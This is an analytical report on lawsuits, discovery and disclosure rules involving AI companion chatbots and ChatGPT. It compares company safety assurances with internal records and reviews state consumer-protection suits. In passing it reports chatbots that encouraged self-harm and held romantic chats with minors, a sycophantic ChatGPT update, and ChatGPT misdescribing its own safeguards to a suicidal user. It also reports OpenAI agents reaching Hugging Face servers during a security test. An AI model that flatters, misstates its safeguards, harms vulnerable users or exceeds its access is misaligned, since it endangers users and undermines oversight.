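Many online services include an arbitration clause in their terms of use. Arbitration usually leaves no public docket, so newspapers have no court records to ask a judge to unseal. Character.AI sought arbitration in the case that the Texas mother A.F. brought over her son. US courts generally enforce these clauses, but minors can often cancel contracts, and judges have disagreed about how that applies to teenagers who agreed to an app's terms. Arbitration is much harder to impose on victims of another user's violence, such as the children at Tumbler Ridge, because they usually never agreed to the terms for that user's account.

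A settlement ends discovery, as it did in Garcia's case against Character.AI, but it doesn't remove documents already filed with the court. The court should still have the sealed version of the brief that Garcia's lawyers filed in September 2025, which includes testimony from the founders that is redacted in the public version. A newspaper could ask the court to unseal that brief, but it could not get the hundreds of documents that the lawyers received and never filed.

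Federal judges can loosen a protective order so that people with similar lawsuits can use the same material, which gives later plaintiffs a better chance of getting it and saves both sides from repeating discovery. Florida, where Garcia sued, also has a Sunshine in Litigation Act that bars courts and private agreements from concealing a "public hazard", including a dangerous product. Whether a federal court would apply that law to a chatbot is uncertain, and a family that has settled has little reason to litigate the question.

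### What companies ask of families

Discovery also lets companies demand private records from the people suing them. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI asked in the Raine case for all documents about memorial services for Adam, including photographs, videos, eulogies, guestbooks and attendance lists. The Financial Times had seen the request itself, which is stronger evidence than a lawyer's description.

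The family's lawyers called the request "unusual" and "intentional harassment". They suggested OpenAI might subpoena people who had known Adam. Many of the mourners would have been teenagers who had just lost a friend. Other parents might decide not to sue if they expected a company to question their children's classmates.

OpenAI may want the list for its defence. The company argues that Adam had been suicidal for years and had reached out to people he trusted, and his friends and relatives could confirm or contradict that. In a wrongful-death case, the family's relationship with the person who died also affects damages, so eulogies might contain relevant evidence. But OpenAI could learn most of this by asking the family to name Adam's close friends, so it is hard to see why it would need the guestbook.

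A judge can narrow a request that is oppressive or invades someone's privacy, and a protective order can keep the public from seeing what the family hands over. Even under such an order, the family still has to give a video of a child's funeral to the company it blames for his death.

### What California makes companies publish

California passed two laws in 2025 that require some disclosure without a lawsuit. Senate Bill 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that general assistants such as ChatGPT may qualify. Companies must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of that procedure. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue.

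Senate Bill 53 covers the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their procedures for handling catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may black out trade secrets. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

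As passed, the two laws would have revealed little of the material discussed so far:

| Record | What the laws would probably have made public |
|---|---|
| Meta's content standards | Its procedure on self-harm, but not its rules on romance, race or false claims |
| Messages about Zuckerberg and parental controls | Nothing |
| Meta's red-teaming of an unreleased chatbot | Nothing |
| GPT-4o's one-week tests | A summary of the results at launch, if the model was large enough, but not the staff's complaints |
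| ChatGPT's referrals of Adam Raine to crisis resources | A yearly total for all users |
| The debate over the Tumbler Ridge account | Nothing |

The summary at launch would have been an improvement, since OpenAI published GPT-4o's results nearly three months late. The yearly total is less useful because it wouldn't distinguish one person who received 100 referrals from 100 people who received one each.

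Senate Bill 53 also prohibits retaliation against employees whose work involves the most serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report. The law would probably not have protected the employees who worried about Van Rootselaar. She killed eight people and wounded 27, by the province's count, which is below the law's threshold, and the law does not list shootings by users among the incidents it covers.

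California's general whistleblower law is broader, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking made to the government or within a company. It doesn't protect someone who gives documents to a reporter, which is how the public learned of Meta's content standards. An employee who thinks a rule is harmful but legal has even less protection.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should not be left to regulate themselves and should have to report violent threats on their platforms. Under such a rule, police might have received Van Rootselaar's messages in June 2025. The public would still have needed a leak or lawsuit to learn about them, because police don't normally publish tips.

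## How do the internal records compare with what the companies told the public?

The internal records show that companies left out things their staff knew or kept promises late, but they rarely prove that a public statement was false. The clearest contradiction is Meta's. In August 2025 it said that it barred its chatbots from romantic conversations with minors, although its content standards had allowed them. OpenAI's promises about testing were mostly too vague to be false, and little is known about what Character.AI's staff knew when the company described its safeguards. Florida sued OpenAI for deception in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. Florida's evidence comes mainly from news reports, other people's lawsuits and OpenAI's own publications.

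### Pairing the promises with the records

The date of a record matters as much as its contents, because a company can't lie about something it doesn't yet know. A test result from 2025 can't make a statement from 2023 dishonest, though it can show that the company should later have corrected the statement.

In the table, "contradiction" means the statement was untrue when the company made it. "Omission" means the statement could be true, but the company left out something that would have changed how people understood it. In other pairs, the company kept a promise late or badly, or the internal record doesn't conflict with the public statement. A few pairs remain unsettled because the record needed to decide them isn't public.

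The figure for OpenAI's computing power comes from Florida's complaint, which cites interviews by The New Yorker. The information about Character.AI's age rating comes from the families' lawsuits.

| Public assurance | Closest record | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta**, March 2025: a notice in chats that messages might be inaccurate | Content standards, until August 2025: no requirement for accuracy | No conflict | Meta disclosed the risk, though the notice soon scrolled off the screen |
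| **Meta**, April 2025: it had not overlooked protections for teenagers | Messages, March 2024: staff "pushed hard" for an off switch, and leaders refused | Omission | Meta had considered a protection and turned it down |
| **Meta**, August 2025: it barred chatbots from romantic conversations with minors | Content standards, until August 2025 | Contradiction | An approved rule allowed them |
| **Meta**, October 2025: parents would get more control over AI characters | Messages, March 2024 | Kept late | Staff had wanted an off switch about 19 months earlier |
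| **Meta**, January 2026: Zuckerberg had wanted explicit chatbots kept from younger users | Message, February 2024 | No conflict | The message supports this, at least for "younger teens" |
| **Character.AI**, until mid-2024: an app-store rating of 12+ | Paper co-written by Noam Shazeer, 2022: chatbots can make "harmful suggestions" | Omission, on weak evidence | Shazeer knew of the general risk, but perhaps not of the risk to teenagers on this app |
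| **Character.AI**, December 2024: a separate model made "sensitive or suggestive content" less likely for teenagers | None public | Unsettled | The company's tests of that model have not come out |
| **Google**, 2024: a "cautious and responsible approach" to AI | Google's alleged refusal to release LaMDA, 2021 | No conflict | The refusal would be an example of caution |
| **OpenAI**, July 2023: a pledge to test new models rigorously | One-week tests, May 2024 | Kept badly | The team finished the tests, but staff felt rushed |
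| **OpenAI**, July 2023: a fifth of its computing power for research on long-term risks | Interviews with insiders: 1–2% | Kept badly, if the sources are right | The team received far less than the public would have expected |
| **OpenAI**, December 2023: its Preparedness Framework | One-week tests, May 2024 | No conflict | The framework set no minimum time, and GPT-4o's ratings allowed its release |
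| **OpenAI**, July 2024: more time for tests in future | Unnamed testers, April 2025: sometimes less than a week | Kept badly, if the sources are right | The hurried schedule had become fairly normal |
| **OpenAI**, August 2024: GPT-4o's top score on self-harm | GPT-4o's score of 73.5% in longer conversations, published August 2025 | Omission | OpenAI gave no separate result for long conversations, though it may not have had one yet |
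| **OpenAI**, February 2025: ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Adam Raine's chats, to April 2025 | Kept badly | ChatGPT broke the rule |
| **OpenAI**, May 2025: testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy | Employees' accounts of a Slack channel about it, spring 2025 | Possible contradiction | The answer depends on what the testers wrote and who read it |
| **OpenAI**, May 2025: problems with behaviour could block a release | Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No conflict | OpenAI did what it had promised |
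| **OpenAI**, October 2025: it had eased "serious mental health issues" | "Code Orange" message, October 2025: a goal of 5% more daily users | Omission | Sam Altman gave no test results and did not mention the pressure to increase use |
| **OpenAI**, by June 2026: ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | None public | Unsettled | The known records concern older models |

The number of rows for each company doesn't reliably measure its honesty, because plaintiffs and leakers look for records that embarrass a company and have little reason to release a memo showing that it kept a promise. Meta also has more contradictions and omissions than Character.AI partly because much more of its internal material is public.

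The companies' later statements tend to be more specific. In 2023 the companies described their general intentions. By 2025 their spokespeople were answering reporters who had a copy of a document, and a direct answer about a particular rule is much easier to check.

### Meta: did it bar romantic chats with minors?

Meta's content standards contradicted what Andy Stone told Reuters in August 2025 about the company's chatbot rules. The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors.

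Stone could also have known this, because Meta had just removed the passages. His best defence is the distinction he drew between Meta's policies and the notes added to them. If Meta has a policy from before August 2025 that clearly barred romantic conversations, publishing it would help him. But his statement would still have been misleading about the rules Meta was using to train its chatbots.

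It is harder to argue that Stone's denial deceived users, because it appeared in a story that also quoted the evidence against it, the rules themselves. In 2024, by contrast, Meta offered its chatbots to users from the age of 13 without telling parents that its rules allowed romance. Parents could reasonably take the minimum age as a sign that the chatbots were suitable for 13-year-olds. Consumer law can treat silence about something important as deception, so a state would probably do better to sue over that silence than over Stone's answer to a reporter.

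In April 2025, Meta denied that it had overlooked protections for teenagers. The denial was literally true but misleading. According to the employees' messages, Meta's staff had noticed the need for parental controls, but its leaders had rejected them. A parent reading the denial would have assumed that Meta had put the protections in place.

State officials did not accept that the leaked rules were a mistake. Eleven days after the Reuters story, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), internal documents showed that Meta had "authorized" its assistants to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children as young as eight. OpenAI also received the letter, so it would struggle to argue that after August 2025 it didn't know the states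 were worried about chatbots and children.

### Character.AI: an age rating and a safer model

Character.AI's terms allowed Americans aged 13 and over to use the app. The families alleged that it was rated 12+ in Apple's app store until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+. Apple bases its ratings partly on developers' answers to questions about their app's content.

An age rating is more likely to mislead a parent than a blog post or a statement to a reporter is. Parents see it when a child asks for an app, and a phone's parental controls can use it to block downloads. It is also fairly specific, because Apple publishes criteria for sexual content and other mature themes. According to the families, the app was rated 12+ the whole time Sewell Setzer used it.

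The public records don't show what Character.AI's staff knew in 2023. Shazeer's 2022 paper doesn't help, because it was about a different model. Character.AI's answers to Apple would help, as would any internal count of how often teenagers' chats turned sexual. The families' lawyers may have seen such records before the settlement, but none are public.

Character.AI was more careful when it later described a separate model for teenagers. It claimed only a reduction in "sensitive or suggestive content", which could be true even if the model remained unsafe. For example, the claim would be true if such content had appeared in 10% of teenagers' chats and the new model cut this to 8%.

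Only Character.AI could have known how large the improvement was. A parent who heard that teenagers had their own model might well have concluded that the app was now safe for them, especially since the company still let teenagers use it. The company's later ban on open-ended chats for under-18s doesn't prove that its description of the model was false.

### OpenAI: the pledge to the White House

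In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new versions of its technology to make sure they wouldn't cause harm, such as by teaching people to build bioweapons. More than a dozen companies, including Meta, eventually made similar commitments. The commitments were voluntary, and the White House said they would stay in effect until similar regulation came into force, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal.

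The word "rigorously" is too vague to settle whether one week of testing was enough for GPT-4o. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company had complied by conducting "extensive internal and external" tests. The preparedness team's representative conceded that the schedule was "just not the best way to do it", but he did not think his team had skimped on the tests. Both were judging the quality of the testing, and neither gave a figure that anyone could check.

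The people who made the pledge also couldn't have known how OpenAI would test a model ten months later. A broken promise is a lie only if the person making it never meant to keep it, and nothing public suggests that here. Held's July 2024 statement that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" is easier to challenge as dishonest because she made it after the tests, but it was partly an opinion.

Very few people would have started using ChatGPT because of a pledge to the White House. The pledge covered bioweapons and cyberattacks, so a parent who read it would not have learned how the chatbot treated a depressed teenager. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, raised a more basic problem when he told the Post that the public had "no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed".

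OpenAI's promise of computing power was much more specific. In July 2023 the company said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling far more advanced AI. According to the people The New Yorker interviewed, the team got 1–2%, much of it on the company's oldest machines. OpenAI broke up the team in 2024, which made the promise impossible to keep in its original form, so it would be a weak defence to say that the company still had three years to provide the rest. But the promise had little to do with the harms now in court, and it is unlikely to have misled someone choosing a chatbot.

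The top score for self-harm that OpenAI reported in GPT-4o's system card relates more directly to those harms, and it was probably accurate for the test the card described. To prove deception, a plaintiff would need an internal result from before April 2025 showing that OpenAI knew the model did much worse in long conversations.

### Florida's suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. Four of the ten claims rest on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which a statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave them worse off. The other claims include negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

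Under this test, a court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation if OpenAI "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If a Florida jury counted 75,000 violations, as a New Mexico jury did in the Meta case, the maximum penalty would be $750 million.

| What Florida calls deceptive | Main evidence Florida offers |
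|---|---|
| Claims that ChatGPT is safe and that safety is "core" to OpenAI's mission | Chats from lawsuits over suicides and shootings |
| The claim that it "helps keep teens safe by default" | Tests by researchers posing as teenagers, who obtained plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury |
| Claims that it can handle complex tasks | A study that found problems in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events, and fines for lawyers who cited invented cases |
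| The impression that OpenAI tests its models adequately | Press reports about GPT-4o's one-week tests |
| ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language | ChatGPT's replies to users |
| OpenAI's failure to warn people about the dangers | OpenAI's own statements about what its models can do |

These claims vary a lot in strength. US courts usually allow puffery, meaning vague boasts that no sensible person would take literally. Florida objects to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and OpenAI can argue that this is puffery, as is the claim that safety is core to its mission. "Safe by default" is less vague, because it describes what happens when a teenager opens the app without changing any settings.

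The evidence against "safe by default" is partly out of date, however. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers posed as teenagers, published its results in August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls. Adam Raine and several other people in the complaint were using GPT-4o. The "safe by default" claim comes from a LinkedIn post that Florida's lawyers cited in June 2026, when OpenAI's newest model was GPT-5.5. Florida's evidence would be stronger if it had run the same tests on ChatGPT that spring.

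Florida could avoid this problem by focusing on the failure to warn. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model "may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes". Florida argues that this proves OpenAI had known of the danger for years. OpenAI can reply that it published the warning, much as Meta told New Mexico's jury that it had disclosed its failures. But hardly any ChatGPT users read technical reports, and Florida points out that OpenAI's advertisements didn't mention that the chatbot can be wrong.

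The claim about "I" is unusual because it treats the chatbot's manner as a false statement by the company. It may be hard to win, since most adults know that ChatGPT is software. A claim about false statements ChatGPT makes about its own safeguards would be stronger. Florida repeats an allegation that the chatbot told Joshua Enneking it would alert the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans for suicide, and then didn't. Later in August 2025, OpenAI wrote publicly that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If the allegation is accurate, ChatGPT described a safeguard that OpenAI had decided not to provide.

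#### Does Florida cite internal documents?

Florida quotes several internal OpenAI records, but it took all of them from news stories or other court cases. They include an email in which Jan Leike told the board that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission", and a memo in which Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Florida also quotes the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which became evidence in Elon Musk's suit against the company.

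The most relevant of these records concern safety reviews. According to The New Yorker, Altman assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, but directors then found that the panel had not approved some of them. In 2023, he reportedly said OpenAI's lawyers had advised that another model didn't need a safety review. The company's general counsel replied, "confused where sam got that impression".

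If accurate, these accounts suggest Altman wasn't always careful about the truth when discussing safety reviews. But he was talking to directors and colleagues, while Florida's deception claim is about what OpenAI told consumers. None of the quoted documents describes how ChatGPT treated teenagers or suicidal people. The state's lawyers also say they have personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements, and allege everything else "upon information and belief".

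Florida's lawyers are sometimes careless with the records they have. They quote the preparedness representative's admission that the GPT-4o tests were "squeezed", but leave out his view that a week was enough. They say GPT-4o "required" months of testing, but OpenAI's framework didn't require that. They also say, without citing a source, that the rushed review led Sutskever and Leike to resign. These errors don't defeat the case, but OpenAI's lawyers are likely to use them to argue that Florida is the one misleading people.

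Fraudulent misrepresentation may be harder to prove than the consumer-protection claims because it requires proof that people relied on the false statement. Florida alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's safety claims, but it doesn't identify anyone who saw the LinkedIn post and let a child use ChatGPT because of it.

Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and to declare its marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). State prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation, the Florida Attorney General announced. They may be able to obtain internal records that the civil lawyers did not have in June.

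### The eight states' suits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Another 42 states, led by New York, are still investigating OpenAI; by comparison, 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

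Platformer described New Mexico's case against Meta as the template. But New Mexico spent more than two years collecting Meta's emails and presentations before its trial, and the eight states are only starting to collect evidence.

Kampmark (2026), in *Defective Products*, lists the claims that Arizona calls deceptive. They cover ChatGPT's marketing since November 2022 and include statements or suggestions that it:

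- is safe for teenagers, has age-appropriate protections and puts safety first
- limits risky or unsafe requests and sensitive content
- encourages critical thinking
- handles complicated tasks without human oversight
- manages personal finances, files tax returns and gives reliable medical advice

The states also object to ChatGPT's 13+ app store rating. If a court accepts that a rating can be deceptive, other states could make the same argument about Character.AI's old 12+ rating.

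The claim about limits on unsafe requests may be the easiest to test, because ChatGPT either refuses a request or doesn't. But since "limits" doesn't mean "prevents", a state would have to show that OpenAI's filters failed so often that an ordinary user would feel misled. Internal failure rates would be valuable evidence for this.

The eight suits against OpenAI make many of the same claims. Kampmark found that the other states largely repeat Arizona's claims, and Arizona's lawyers seem to have borrowed from Florida's. Both states use the same words to accuse OpenAI of offering minors a tool that "feigns human compassion" so that it can gather their data without their parents' supervision. The claims may still be true, but their repetition across the suits isn't independent evidence for them.

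In a 73-page complaint, Arkansas accuses OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while knowing of serious risks (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The state also alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long. It seeks $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. It also wants outside monitors to confirm OpenAI's safeguards before the company resumes testing its most advanced models.

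That last request has little to do with teenagers. The states cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, during a security test, gained access to servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they follow human values. The incident may help the states argue that OpenAI's testing was worse than it claimed, but it is poor evidence that the company misled parents about a chatbot.

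The news reports on the eight complaints don't describe any internal OpenAI document that the states obtained. The states allege that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press report. Discovery could produce test results and records of launch decisions, which would make both points easier to prove.

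OpenAI faces about 80 injury and state lawsuits in the US, according to the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns*, 2026). This unofficial count is probably rough, since the blog lists Pennsylvania among the states suing OpenAI but links to that state's complaint against Character.AI.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about Florida's suit, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026). In response to the eight states, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that "no system can be perfect" and that the company had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. He pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and versions of the model suited to a user's age. He also said OpenAI would work with states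 on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The company said that users must be at least 13 and that those under 18 need a parent's permission. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

The accusation could be true even if these figures are accurate, because an average doesn't show whether a small number of teenagers spend hours a day confiding in the chatbot. Adam Raine was sending more than 300 chats a day before he died. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media also questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. If OpenAI often mistakes teenagers for adults, its figures leave out some of the people the states are most worried about.

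OpenAI's statement was mostly about its current product, while the states accuse it of misleading people since 2022. In August 2026, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around topics such as suicide and sexual conversations. The Associated Press noted that all the allegations may concern events before that launch. The new version could help OpenAI argue that it doesn't need a court order to make ChatGPT safer. But it wouldn't excuse earlier false statements, and the states doubt that the current version is less dangerous.

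Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies, and that the people harmed were already in crisis. Both arguments are weaker against claims of misleading advertising than in the families' cases. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so it does little to defend OpenAI's own statements about safety. It may help against Florida's complaint about the chatbot saying "I". A user's earlier illness is relevant to what caused a death, but not to whether an advertisement was true.

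The phrase "industry-leading" is a safety assurance that states could test. Common Sense Media said in October that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product. OpenAI presumably tested those protections before the August launch, and the results would be the first internal record that a court could compare directly with the company's current promises to parents.

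## Do the documents show deception, or disagreement and error?

Meta and OpenAI both overruled staff who had doubts about their chatbots, but the public documents don't prove that either company set out to deceive people. Meta deliberately refused parental controls, and no public record gives the reason. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users. This looks more like a sincere mistake by managers who trusted the wrong numbers than an attempt to deceive. Either conclusion could change, because outsiders have seen only a small part of each company's records.

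### Deception, misjudgment or disorganisation

State attorneys general accuse the companies of lying. "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans," said Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, in October 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. The strongest argument for deception is that leaders heard a warning, turned down a remedy, and went on offering the product to teenagers as if nobody had raised a concern. That argument doesn't require a memo ordering anyone to lie. A company may be able to defend each statement separately, but if its mistakes were honest, some should favour caution, and most seem to favour growth.

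Jurors have accepted similar accusations against Meta. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*). Another New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times on subjects such as data privacy, hate speech and misinformation (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). Neither verdict was about Meta's statements on chatbots. One-sided mistakes are also weaker evidence of deception than they seem, because nobody sues over a chatbot that was too cautious.

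A company can misjudge a risk without lying about it. A safety team's job is to look for harm, while a product manager also sees the many people who enjoy a chatbot or get useful help from it. They can read the same evidence and honestly disagree about the risk.

Gains in use show up sooner than rare harms, which can tilt that disagreement in favor of growth. Suppose an update causes a serious crisis in one user in 100,000. A company that tries it on 10,000 people has about a 90% chance of seeing no crisis, but it will quickly see whether people come back more often. Once 100 million people have the update, it will cause about 1,000 crises. A manager who trusted the trial would have made an honest mistake.

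The manager may also have a career reason to believe the good news. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking how often people used the chatbot was controversial inside OpenAI in early 2023, when some colleagues asked why it mattered. Two years later, usage had become very important to the company. Penalties do little to offset this pressure at a company as rich as Meta. The $942 million that New Mexico won equals less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which Ortutay and Yu put at about $60 billion.

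Disorganisation is the least sinister explanation, and it fits much of the record. Several departments approved Meta's rulebook of more than 200 pages, and each could have assumed that another had checked the entries on children. If different teams wrote different entries, that could explain why the rules were strict about pictures of Taylor Swift but lax about romance with a child. Even a good rule can fail, because engineers have to turn it into training, and a model may behave differently in conversations unlike those it was trained on. OpenAI's published rules barred ChatGPT from encouraging self-harm during the period when Adam Raine was using it.

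An error can become deception. If a company writes a bad rule by accident, discovers it, and keeps telling parents that its chatbots are safe, it is deceiving them from the time of the discovery.

### What evidence would tell them apart?

Four questions help to separate the explanations. The table shows the answers we would expect under each.

| Question | Deception | Misjudgment | Disorganisation |
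|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the warning, and when? | Whoever approved the public statement, before it went out | The decision-maker, who considered it and disagreed | Junior staff, whose warning never reached the decision-maker |
| Did the public statement change afterwards? | No, or it became vaguer | Yes, once new evidence changed the leaders' minds | Yes, once someone senior noticed the mismatch |
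| Did anyone write down why leaders overruled staff? | No, or the private reason differs from the public one | Yes, and the reason deals with the risk | No, because nobody made a clear decision |
| Did the company act on bad results? | It hid them or carried on | It acted when they contradicted its beliefs | One team acted and another didn't |

The date of a warning is usually the most useful evidence, because emails and test reports are dated and a company can't easily dispute the dates. The lack of a written reason for a decision is much weaker evidence of deception, because busy managers often settle things in a meeting and write nothing down, whatever their motives.

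### Meta's refusal of parental controls

In early 2024 the leaders of Meta's generative-AI group refused their colleagues' request for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, reportedly because of a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Since senior people saw the request and rejected it, disorganisation is a poor explanation. But it isn't clear from the messages whether anyone had explained the danger to Zuckerberg.

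Meta didn't tell parents about any of this. Companies don't normally announce the features they reject, so Meta's silence about the missing switch proves little on its own. Parents would have cared far more that safety staff were worried about sexualised companions and that employees were discussing romance chatbots for users under 18. Meta's silence about those worries and discussions is the best evidence of deception in the chatbot records. In April 2025, more than a year after the refusal, Meta was still denying that it had overlooked protections for teenagers.

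Meta's reason for the refusal would help to settle the question. A memo in which staff argued that teenagers need some privacy from their parents would support misjudgment. The states would have a stronger case if staff had argued that the switch would drive away too many teenage users, particularly if Meta had given the public a different reason.

Meta seems to have been much quicker to stop a chatbot product it hadn't released than to withdraw one that people were already using. It says it cancelled the unreleased product after it failed most of its red-teaming tests in June 2025. But teenagers kept access to at least some of Meta's characters for about nine months after The Wall Street Journal reported sexual roleplay with them.

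Meta made a deliberate choice and did not disclose the concerns behind the request. Nobody outside the company has seen its reason for that choice, so it is unclear whether its leaders believed the risk was small or knew it was not and kept quiet.

### OpenAI's release of the flattering update

OpenAI's managers knew before releasing the April 2025 update that some expert testers had doubts about it, though the warning they received may have been vague.

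OpenAI's public statements changed within days. On Friday 25 April, Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its replies, and on Monday they began restoring an older version of the model. OpenAI first explained the update as an attempt to make the chatbot's personality more intuitive. In a fuller review on 2 May, it added that testers had expressed doubts and that managers had gone ahead anyway.

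OpenAI published the warning a week later, which a company determined to hide it probably would not have done. But OpenAI had less to lose by then, because users had already found the fault.

OpenAI also wrote that it launched the update because people in the trials had liked it. This fits misjudgment well, but OpenAI gave the explanation after the failure, and people tend to make their past decisions sound neater than they were. A note from before the launch would be better evidence.

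The strongest criticism is that OpenAI should have known how to test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, while OpenAI was still preparing its own tests three years later. That supports a claim of carelessness, which doesn't require proof that anybody lied.

OpenAI's decision to restore the March version is harder to excuse. Judging by Altman's public complaint, that version was also too flattering, so the company left people using a model with a milder form of a fault it now knew about. If internal messages show that managers understood the risk to vulnerable users by then, the decision would look more like Meta's than like the previous week's mistake.

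### Reasons to distrust the documents

Meta accuses New Mexico of picking documents that give a false impression, an objection that deserves attention. Suppose one message in 1,000 is alarming at a careful company, and ten in 1,000 are at a careless one. If each company hands over 300,000 messages, lawyers will find about 300 alarming ones at the careful company and 3,000 at the careless one. A court filing needs perhaps 30, so the two filings could look equally damning even though the careless company has ten times as many alarming messages.

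A working safety process also produces alarming messages, and a company whose files show no internal arguments about risk should worry us more. In 2020, OpenAI's staff looked into Replika, a companion app that used its technology, and then argued about it in memos and on Slack. Gretchen Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If OpenAI had kept working with Replika, the same memos might have become exhibits in a lawsuit.

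Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI wrote that, looking back, its testers' comments "were hinting at something important." Before the launch, managers had to decide how much weight to give a feeling that some colleagues couldn't fully explain. OpenAI also wrote that even a year earlier, people hadn't used ChatGPT as much for deeply personal advice. Krueger's tests on suicidal thoughts show that some employees had seen the danger long before, but not that the managers of 2025 remembered her work.

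The most practical objection is that companies may respond by keeping fewer candid records of harm. A company that counts conversations about suicide creates a number that lawyers can quote, which it could avoid by not counting. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes concern that firms have reduced sensitive research, or restricted access to it, since Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's studies in 2021. Staff may also keep testing but stop writing frankly about the results, and instead discuss them on calls or copy a lawyer into every message.

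Amy Mushahwar, a partner at the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, drew the opposite lesson from this year's verdicts against social media companies. She thinks companies, including those that make generative AI, will need evidence that their engineers carry out their safety policies. "You should have metrics if you have a safety program," she said in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*.

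A company that refuses to test can still be liable, because negligence covers dangers it should have known about. Vague records also weaken its defence, because a company that stops writing down its reasons can't later prove they were honest. Judges and juries could reduce the incentive to stop testing by giving a company credit when it finds a bad result and cancels the product.

### Who holds the rest of the file?

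Plaintiffs answer that they can choose only from what the company gives them. Axios reported that even after New Mexico won its court fight for Meta's chatbot records, it was unclear which ones the company would hand over. The state also wanted testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claims the company's legal team interfered with research on young people's safety. Meta declined to consent to a subpoena for him and called his testimony irrelevant, according to Briefly.

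Records can also disappear. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that The New York Times and other news organisations asked a federal judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT conversations. They also accused it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's replies for their work. These are allegations in a copyright case, not findings about safety records. Federal rules let a judge tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company only if the company meant to keep them from the other side.

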